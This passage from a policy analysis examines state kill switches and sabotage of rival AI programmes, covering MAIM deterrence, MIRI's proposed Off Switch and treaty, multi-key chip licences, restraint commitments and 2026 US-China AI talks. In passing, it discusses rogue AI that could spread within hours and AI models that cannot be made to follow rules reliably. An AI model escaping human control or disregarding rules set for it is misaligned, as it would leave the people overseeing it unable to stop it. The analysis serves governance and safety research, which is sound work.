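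The leader would still have only six months to use its advantage if the follower automated its research soon afterwards. Five years of weapons research is of limited use until somebody has built and tested the weapons, and factories may not speed up as much as research does. The reply therefore shows that a decisive advantage is possible, but it doesn't answer Mazarr's objection about the time it takes to turn a discovery into a product.

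Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the race, a large *H*₀ does not make the added harm, *H*₁ − *H*₀, small. A sabotage programme could be more dangerous in a frightening race than in a calm one, because each side would read more into it. MAIM also works only if both governments are worried. IAPS, the think tank that published Delaney's later review of the debate, lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence among the policies that MAIM's supporters might favour. But believing that AI will be decisive also makes war more likely, a problem Clark describes as a trap for people who work on AI policy.

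### How much of the capability already exists

Hendrycks and Khoja next argue that states already have the means and the habit of preparing such attacks. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and military hackers look for ways to disrupt it even when little is at stake. Large data centres are hard to bury. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Companies would rather put their effort into staying ahead than into fixing these weaknesses.

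Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure and Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres support much of this. Some methods would not require a break-in. Clancy and Naugle expect states to run information campaigns that feed local anger about new data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. A planning dispute in Virginia, for example, could delay construction.

However, damaging a rival's AI is much easier than stopping it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, March 2025) was RAND's first detailed criticism of MAIM. Mazarr later summarised the paper as arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

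Abecassis has similar doubts about cyberattacks. Developers watch a training run closely and keep earlier copies of the model, so they can usually restart from the last good one. A worm that destroys hardware would have to spread across different machines run by different operators, some of whom could cut the power before it reached them. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay mentions, the teams playing China and the United States often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The projects slowed down, but Abecassis had not yet seen any attack, including missile strikes, halt one. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

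A calculation shows why a halt is difficult. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of the stock but leaves the factories alone. The chips due over the next year would equal the entire stock before the attack, so the country would be back to its old total in about eleven months if it could still house and power them. An attack on the factories would do more lasting damage, but the most important ones are in Taiwan, so it could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

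An eleven-month delay may still be enough for MAIM's purpose. If the leader is six months ahead, a delay of that length lets the follower catch up. It would not prevent superintelligence from eventually being built, so the existing capability is doubtful as a way to stop it, even though it could slow a rival considerably.

Abecassis also asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has seen states threaten or sabotage AI projects to stop their progress. Governments may not yet be frightened enough, they may fear retaliation, or they may have done it without being caught. Wildeford and Delaney point to norms, since training a model is seen as normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Critics at RAND called the threat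 of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence.

That answer may persuade a government that already feels threatened, but it would be much less persuasive to one whose laboratory had just lost its cooling plant to sabotage, particularly if that government did not think it had been seeking dominance.

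### When stopping costs as much as sabotage

The threat of sabotage may not deter rivals even when a state can carry it out. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that gives in to MAIM loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if it refused and its rivals sabotaged the programme. It might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

Some symbols help to show when this objection holds. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *c* the cost of trying, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops the attempt. Let *K* be any further punishment that comes with successful sabotage, and *W* the value to the state of holding back. It is deterred when

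*W* > (1 − *s*)*V* − *sK* − *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 1,000, trying costs 50 and holding back is worth nothing. If sabotage is the only punishment, it deters only when its chance of success is above 95%, and few covert operations are that reliable. Adding a punishment of 500 when sabotage succeeds lowers the requirement to about 63%. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to add punishment of this kind, because sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Attacking a rival's wider economy or armed forces would be a harsher punishment, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

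Raising *W* is the safer way to make the threat work. If holding back is worth 400 because the rival also holds back and neither ends up dominated, sabotage needs only a 55% chance of success to deter, even without further punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on a similar idea when they say states would prefer to keep each other's projects visible and vulnerable. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also favour deterrence over racing, because deterrence would slow both sides.

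A government that wants a kill switch to win the race offers its target very little *W*. If Washington disabled Chinese training runs while American companies pressed ahead, China would gain almost nothing by stopping. It would have strong reasons to hide its work, protect it and prepare a switch of its own. The argument for MAIM therefore provides little support for a one-sided programme, and whether rivals could trust each other to slow down together depends on agreements and inspection.

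Hendrycks and Khoja also reply to RAND that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat might lead that state to avoid the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and would force it to spend money on protection. If it hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would know it was belligerent and could "consider sober next steps".

The last part of this answer is hard to accept, because a government that feared sabotage would harden its data centres whether it wanted dominance or only to keep its research safe. Treating protection as proof of aggression recreates the security dilemma. The commenter who answered Wildeford and Delaney on the capability gap also suggests that a state could threaten to attack a project that tried to build a large underground data centre. That would create the same motive for an early strike that Fordow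 gave Israel.

Supporters of MAIM therefore reject the protection that the Rideout strategy depends on. Delaney's list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race includes stopping short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can monitor a laboratory and sabotage it without missiles. But weaker security would make it easier for criminals to steal a dangerous model, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping such models away from terrorists.

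### Red lines and the speed of a recursion

For the threat to work, a state must also be able to stop a project in time. Hendrycks's example of a red line, an activity that would justify sabotage, is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. Abecassis replies that acting at that point may be too late. Some people think a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could finish before a foreign government had recognised it and responded. A developer could also approach the line gradually, handing over a little more research to its models each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

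Drawing the line earlier brings other problems. A model that is better at ordinary programming will usually also be better at AI research, so it is hard to ban dangerous progress and allow the rest. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. They can also make a finished model more capable with new tools or further training, even after a foreign inspector has judged it harmless.

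Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, and that inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Many laws also work despite using vague words such as "reasonable".

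Cyberattacks on infrastructure are a limited guide to deterring AI research, because the two sides may not agree that anything dangerous has happened in a laboratory. If hackers black out Chicago, everyone will know about the attack, and only the response is uncertain. But an American official might honestly think that a laboratory was using agents to fix software, while a Chinese official thought it had begun recursive self-improvement. Vagueness about the punishment can make a rival cautious, but it gives little guidance if neither side can tell whether the offence has occurred.

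Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could make states accept them. Abecassis points out that this plan is circular. A state needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified, but it has to make a believable threat of sabotage to get the inspections. It could instead threaten something other than dangerous AI projects, but the threatened country would have good reason to resist blackmail.

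Delaney's review gives rough probabilities for the steps in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its supporters forecast.

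The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would carry out such attacks and America would refuse to back down. Delaney does not say how often that would lead to a major war. These are one analyst's judgements, and he calls the three steps only largely independent, so the 17% is approximate. Still, they suggest that anyone who takes MAIM seriously should also take seriously the possibility that it fails after the attacks have begun.

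### What a declared programme would add

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that great powers can already damage each other's AI. If so, a new programme would add less danger than its critics fear and less deterrence than its supporters hope, though Hendrycks and Khoja do not draw this conclusion. The case for or against the attempt then has to rest on what changes when a government sets up a dedicated programme and announces it. The government would probably create a target list, a budget and a doctrine, and signal its intent.

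The target list may add the least, because armed forces would probably compile one without a kill switch programme. Clancy and Naugle note that Cold War planners kept lists of aircraft, airfields, missile silos and the facilities that served them, and they find it plausible that states will target data centres that support military AI in the same way. A dedicated programme might still reveal which building held the main training run, which would make a strike look easier to a president considering one.

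A budget makes the programme last because it pays people to find new weaknesses and maintain old access, and they may lose their jobs if their superiors decide that the rival is harmless or the tool is useless. The US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) similarly helped keep Soviet weapons projects going. Even if the programme never works, its budget is one of the clearest ways it adds to the danger, because officials may trust the tool more as they spend more on it.

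A deterrence doctrine could increase the danger or reduce it. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, says the United States lacks a clear posture for deterring theft, sabotage and coercion aimed at its own AI. It recommends a detailed, largely classified framework to guide officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. The responses it mentions include sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Such a doctrine could prevent a hasty attack by settling in advance what evidence officials need and who may give the order.

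But if Washington announced both that doctrine and a kill switch, it would be claiming the right to sabotage other countries' AI while promising to punish anyone who sabotaged its own. Beijing could hardly regard the threat of malfunction as mutual. Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy in which the United States protects its projects and commits to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They consider it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

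The signal matters most because it changes what the rival believes without changing what the builder can do. In the earlier example, Chinese analysts put the chance of a successful American attack at 5%. If an announcement persuaded them that Washington was twice as likely to use the switch, their estimate would rise to 10%. That would exceed the 6% threshold for war of a government that thought its survival as a great power was at stake.

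A threat deters, however, only if the rival can make itself safer by complying. Let *p*ᵣ be the chance of successful sabotage that China expects if it races, and *p*ₕ the chance it expects if it holds back. If sabotage would cost it *L* and racing offers it an extra gain of *B*, it holds back when

(*p*ᵣ − *p*ₕ)*L* > *B*.

Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *B* is 200. The probabilities in the table are invented. They describe what China believes, so they apply even if the switch does not work.

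| American policy | Chance of sabotage if China races | Chance if China holds back | Loss China avoids by holding back | Does China hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declared programme | 30% | 20% | 100 | No |
| Declared programme with limits China believes | 40% | 10% | 300 | Yes |
| Declared programme with limits China doubts | 50% | 40% | 100 | No |

If China believes the limits on sabotage, complying makes it safer, so it has less reason to race or to strike first. If it doubts them, it will race as before and be twice as afraid of sabotage if it stops. A more alarming threat is no improvement if it makes sabotage seem more likely whether or not China complies.

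False alarms would put China at risk of attack even if it held back. In an earlier example, American intelligence wrongly reported a breakthrough in 5% of the months when there was none. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If Washington acted on every alarm, China would face nearly even odds of an attack even in a year of complete restraint.

A switch that does not work creates a further problem if China tests the threat. American officials would order the cyberattack, and it would fail to stop the training run. They could then back down, which would weaken later threats, or escalate to missile attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone and would be dangerously unstable. A country whose cyber weapon does not work is already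 in that position, but may not discover it until a crisis.

Whether the threat of sabotage could keep the peace therefore depends mainly on conditions that many kill switch programmes would not meet. The builder would have to announce its limits, restrain its own AI and convince the rival that compliance brings safety. A secret tool for winning the race meets none of these conditions, and would add to the danger if it became known.

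### Findings that would decide between them

Evidence that the programme adds danger would have to separate its effects from those of the AI race. China already protects its supply chains, improves its nuclear forces and hacks American infrastructure, so an increase in these activities would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the Chinese government ordered developers to shorten safety tests soon after learning of the programme, or prepared attacks on the particular American units that ran it. Records showing that American officials took a harder line in a crisis because they trusted the kill switch would be equally strong evidence.

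The best evidence of a benefit would be a rival stopping the specific activity that the doctrine named as a reason for sabotage. Suppose Washington named unsupervised AI research, and Beijing stopped it but kept building data centres and training ordinary models. Deterrence would be a plausible explanation, because a lack of money or chips would probably have slowed the other work too. It would also count in the programme's favour if the United States did not act on a false alarm because the doctrine required a second source.

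Researchers could test part of this by adapting the wargame by Schneider and colleagues so that live teams play both countries and all start with ordinary missiles and hackers. Some of the teams playing the builder, chosen at random, would also receive a dedicated AI kill switch that, unknown to either team, did not work. Some of these teams would have to announce the switch with clear limits, some would have to announce it without limits, and the rest would keep it secret. The researchers could then compare each group with the teams that had no switch, counting how often they struck first, rushed their AI development or agreed to stop.

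## Switches built by agreement and promises of restraint

In nearly every case so far, one state controls the kill switch and the state whose AI it could disable has no say. If the danger comes from this one-sided control, two governments could install much the same equipment by agreement and have far less to fear from it. An agreement would help less if the danger comes from the power to stop a country's AI, no matter who holds it. Governments could also do without switches and try to convince one another that they will not threaten each other with AI or sabotage.

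### A switch held by several states

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, because they think superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this ability an "Off Switch". Governments would prepare the technology, laws and institutions in advance so that a legitimate authority could stop AI work worldwide for years or decades.

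Their examples of such an authority include the American government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states. If Washington alone held a worldwide Off Switch, it would have the largest disabling capability anyone has proposed. The same equipment could be a shared switch if a council that included China ran it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low if countries coordinate a halt and high if they threaten each other with sabotage. But they favour the halt, and their rating assumes that governments have already agreed to build the Off Switch, which they consider the hardest step.

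According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), authorities would have to know where AI chips are, gather them into registered data centres, check what they are doing and have a way to stop them. They could do some of this with existing technology, for example by tracking shipments from manufacturers, inspecting data centres, and fitting kill switches or slower connections inside them. Chips that report their own location or enforce rules by themselves are much further off.

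The version that is ready now therefore depends on people at the site. This suits a shared switch, because if a Chinese data centre stops only when inspectors and local staff disconnect it, nobody in Maryland can shut it down by surprise. But the Chinese government could expel the inspectors.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns these methods into a draft treaty. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

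A council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. If one of them suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But that decision would require consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. The two countries would keep using their own spies and satellites, and the treaty's technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both.

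Among its members, such a treaty would remove much of the reason to fear a switch. Chinese officials would know where the stopping equipment was, who could use it and what would justify its use. It should also make false alarms rarer. In the earlier example, only about one American alarm in four was correct. Suppose that registered sites and regular inspections raise the detection rate to 90% and cut false alarms to 0.5% of months. The probability that an alarm is correct becomes

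0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.79.

### When a state refuses

Under the draft treaty, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, sanctions and other pressure should come first. The member taking action has to publish its reasons and stop once the danger is over. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

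These rules make it easier to attack a suspected site than to inspect it. An inspection needs the consent of the whole council, but a member can launch a Protective Action on its own judgement. If China vetoed an inspection of one of its sites, American officials might treat the veto as part of their evidence for a strike.

Protective Actions also apply to states that never signed the treaty, so it gives the two strongest countries in the world the ability to disable those states' AI. A small state could do little about this, but Russia could threaten nuclear retaliation. Russia would also have the same reasons to hide, harden or speed up its AI work that China would have if America built a switch alone.

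A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over, and other members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. If China left, the United States would be threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, much as it would under MAIM.

Enforcing the treaty by force therefore brings back the original problem, but for fewer states and less of the time. While the treaty holds, the United States and China do not target each other. Members that comply can also expect to be safe, and without that expectation the threat of sabotage would not deter anyone. Scher and colleagues spell out the use of force because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules. They accept that governments still lack the political will for any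 of this, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

A moratorium on new AI chips would be easier to check. Barnett and colleagues point out that rivals could each verify independently that the few dozen advanced chip factories had stopped production. They add that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and they hope this possibility would encourage rivals to cooperate. This resembles the reasoning behind MAIM, and a state whose factories were at risk would probably react in the same way.

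Scher and colleagues also mention three ways to discourage withdrawal but leave them out of their draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, place important equipment in third countries that could seize it, or use chips that need several countries' permission to run.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Digital signatures are a natural way to build the operating licences for AI chips that CNAS proposed in 2024. The licensing authority uses a secret key to sign a message that names a chip and gives an expiry date. A protected circuit on the chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If no new message arrives by the expiry date, the chip slows down or stops.

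Sharing control means requiring more than one signature. Suppose that *n* governments hold keys and a chip needs *k* of their signatures to keep running. It stops when

*n* − *k* + 1

of them refuse. If the United States and China hold the only two keys and both must sign, one refusal is enough. Washington can then still stop Chinese chips, but Beijing can also stop American ones. If either signature is enough, each government can keep its own chips running whatever the other does. Nobody can then suffer a shutdown without consenting to it, but the licence is useless against a government that breaks the rules.

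A larger group offers a compromise. With five keyholders and three required signatures, it takes three refusals to stop a chip. If each government had an independent 5% chance of refusing for a bad reason, such as a trade quarrel, the chips would stop wrongly about 0.1% of the time, compared with nearly 10% if there were only two governments and both had to sign. But governments do not decide independently. If three of the five were close American allies, China would assume that the United States could arrange three refusals, and would regard the shared switch as American-controlled.

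When two governments can each stop the other's chips, the advantage of acting first depends on where they keep their keys. If shutting down American AI also disabled the system that issues licences for China's chips, the side that moved first would win. If both governments keep their keys well away from their AI, the victim can shut down the attacker's chips in return, so striking first brings little advantage, much as submarines removed the advantage of a nuclear first strike. A state that was losing the AI race might still welcome the exchange, because it would lose less than its rival.

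The length of the licence affects how quickly the switch works. If a government stops renewing 60-day licences that expire on different dates, the average chip has 30 days left to run. That delay gives diplomats time to settle a dispute, but would make the switch useless against a rogue AI that spreads within hours. Mark Nitzberg's variant, in which each chip needs a new message every minute, could stop a rogue AI quickly, but would also be a much better weapon for a surprise attack.

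China would have particular trouble trusting the keys, because an Nvidia chip that worked with the joint licence might also respond to a hidden command, as Beijing suspected of the H20. The United States would have the same worry about chips designed by Huawei. Each country might insist on inspecting the other's chip designs and factories, which companies guard closely. Licences could also be forged if the cryptography behind their signatures were broken, and AI models found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography in 2026.

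Any licence scheme would also at first miss the millions of AI chips already in use, which have no such lock. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could probably get around remote monitoring based on current technology, and that some might refuse to update their chips' software. They therefore want inspectors on site, or the chips switched off, until the technology matures. Licences could later replace some inspectors, but someone would still have to find the chips.

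### Showing that AI will not be used to dominate

Unlike a shared switch, which limits what states can do, a promise of restraint is meant to change what their rivals expect them to do. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell of the research organisation GovAI and O. E. Guest of IAPS, examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. If China believed the promise, it would have less reason to start a preventive war or sabotage American laboratories.

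| Commitment | Why a rival might believe it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular diplomacy | Breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation, and frequent contact may reveal a change of aims | Talk is cheap, and a dominant state would depend less on its reputation |
| Training AI models to respect other states' sovereignty | The models would refuse to help with an attack | Developers cannot make models follow such rules reliably, and rivals cannot easily check |
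| Appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over secret weapons and the use of force | Foreign governments can see laws and appointments, and a president who defied Congress might pay a political price | Officials change, and voters may not mind a broken promise to a rival |
| Placing valuable assets, such as AI chips, in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise | America might gain far more from domination than it lost |
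| Building weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | America could not use them to strike first | America could deceive the weapons' sensors or build others without the restriction |
| Automatic damage to important American assets after an American first strike | The punishment would need no further decision | A rival could fake the evidence that sets it off |

The last of these could be a kill switch that a state aims at itself. Patell and Guest's example is a device that would cut power to crucial military data centres if it detected an American first strike. They note that Chinese hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon may already have given Beijing a manual version. The United States could train new AI systems that the device did not cover. They consider this idea, the restricted weapons and the assets held abroad speculative, and think today's American government is very unlikely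 to accept them.

Most of the commitments face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a state that AI has made much stronger. Suppose that dominating China would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive American government. If it has already spent 200 on a reassuring gesture, that money is gone whatever it does next, so it still gains by attacking. If it has placed assets worth 200 in another country, it would lose them by attacking but would still come out 800 ahead. The promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it, *m*, is at least as large as the gain from domination, *V*:

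*m* ≥ *V*.

Intentions can also change once domination is within reach, which is the commitment problem again. A rival certain of American dominance would have little reason to be reassured.

Patell and Guest think real rivals would be much less certain than that, which makes the task easier. China may doubt that AI can overcome nuclear deterrence, that America will be the one to achieve it, or that America would want to use such power against China. Suppose Chinese officials put the chances of these three things at 50%, 50% and 40%. Multiplied together, they come to 10%, which is above the 6% at which a very frightened government went to war in an earlier example. If American commitments cut the last figure to 20%, the combined chance falls to 5%. The commitments need not be permanent, because China may expect to catch up.

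Still, a promise to respect China's survival would not rule out a kill switch. An American government could keep that promise while disabling every large training run in China, since the Chinese state would survive. Washington would also have to limit sabotage to reassure Beijing about the switch.

Congress could make it harder for a president to use an untested switch on impulse. American law normally requires a president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but the president can limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress or delay it. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these exceptions. A stronger requirement to consult Congress before using force might not cover the switch. One such bill defined a significant conflict as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, while a cyberattack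 on a data centre might take a minute.

### A pledge not to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, which would rule out sabotage. Washington would make the promise part of its official doctrine, be open about its military posture and use new AI capabilities with visible restraint. The two countries could also work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

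Mazarr doesn't expect a promise alone to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He would add better intelligence, so that neither side imagines a breakthrough that has not happened, and continued investment, so that neither falls decisively behind. Resilience matters most, because if a first strike would not stop American AI, the United States need not trust China to keep its promise, and the same applies in reverse.

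A kill switch programme would contradict the pledge. If the United States made the promise while keeping implants in Chinese networks, one security audit in Shanghai could expose the lie, and China would have reason to doubt other American promises too. The pledge therefore makes a secret programme riskier, but not impossible. The call for better intelligence is also in some tension with the pledge, because spying software can look like an implant.

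Mazarr's confidence depends on AI progressing gradually, as he expects, and he accepts that one obvious threshold could change leaders' minds. The pledge would be weakest at that moment, because a government that expected to lose everything would have little reason to keep its word. The pledge also does nothing to stop a rogue AI, so a government worried about one would still want some kind of switch.

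### Lessons from the test-ban talks

States need a way to check that others are keeping these agreements. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode to explain why limits on AI may be difficult to verify.

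Neither number of visits, three or seven, came from a scientific calculation. Suppose there were 20 unexplained tremors a year and one was a hidden test. Inspectors choosing at random would find it 15% of the time with three visits and 35% of the time with seven. If the Soviet Union cheated once a year for five years, the chance of catching it at least once would be 56% with three visits a year and 88% with seven. Even after a seismologist had worked out these odds, a government would still have to decide whether 56% was enough.

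Daley discusses a more modest agreement than MIRI's treaty. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but they could make their models as capable as they liked. Even this would require each state to value warning of the other's training runs more than the chance to surprise it. If the leading state believed that a short lead would become permanent, it would have no reason to take part.

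Inspectors would also learn more than whether a country was cheating. To check the size of a training run, they might ask how many chips the developer is using, how they are connected, how heavily it uses them and for what work. The answers could reveal which sites support the armed forces and how quickly the country could expand its computing power. A register of large clusters and their power supplies would also show a rival what to attack, so an agreement to share one kill switch could give each side information it needed to build its own.

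Better technology may not solve this. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), tools that help a state check compliance can make arms control harder, because the same information may give that state a military advantage. Daley adds that AI can find patterns in records that seem harmless. A few years of reports on chip use might reveal a laboratory's development schedule, and an adversary could reanalyse the stored data later with a better model.

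Politicians can use the remaining doubt to oppose an agreement. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects the same with AI, and thinks these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying limits what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt, and critics use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

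He proposes monitoring systems that show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible, and that let the inspected country check what they collected. Scientists from both sides could test them before negotiators settle their positions. A group of scientific experts did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the work took two decades. An AI agreement would need results much sooner, and its monitoring would have to detect a forbidden training run before the developer finished and copied the model.

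NIPP, an American think tank, objects more broadly that arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology built into ordinary industry. MIRI and Daley partly answer this by counting computing power, which large training runs still need in large amounts. But this measure will not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer staying within the limit could match a model that originally needed 27 times as much computing power. Their treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which would be much harder to inspect than a data centre.

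Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and says these agreements have nothing to slow a collapse in trust. A promise between two governments not to attack each other's AI, with no inspection, would have the same weakness. It would be much easier to negotiate than a shared switch, but it could fail in the kind of crisis it was meant for.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

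The two governments are still far from any of these arrangements. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that they held their first AI dialogue just before the Washington summit of September 2026, while Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After the summit they announced, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" only because Trump dislikes the latter term.

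China and the US also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Those communications could matter as much as the AI channel if one side found an implant during a confrontation over Taiwan. Xi Jinping said at the same summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

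By November Trump's public position had softened. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

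The statements on human control give little detail. In China's account of the Shenzhen talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this. If both governments kept to it, an automated system would be less likely to answer a suspected act of sabotage with a missile, but neither has explained how the other could check that it was complying.

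The incident channel is the most practical step so far, because a government could use it to warn of a rogue AI or ask about a suspicious failure. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for a 23 November discussion, described the dialogue and the channel as moving forward.

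Neither government is publicly known to have raised attacks on AI infrastructure with the other, though officials may have done so in private. The September announcements cover AI's risks and benefits and AI incidents, but do not mention sabotage. Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. That description leaves it unclear whether China could use the channel to ask about American code in a Chinese data centre.
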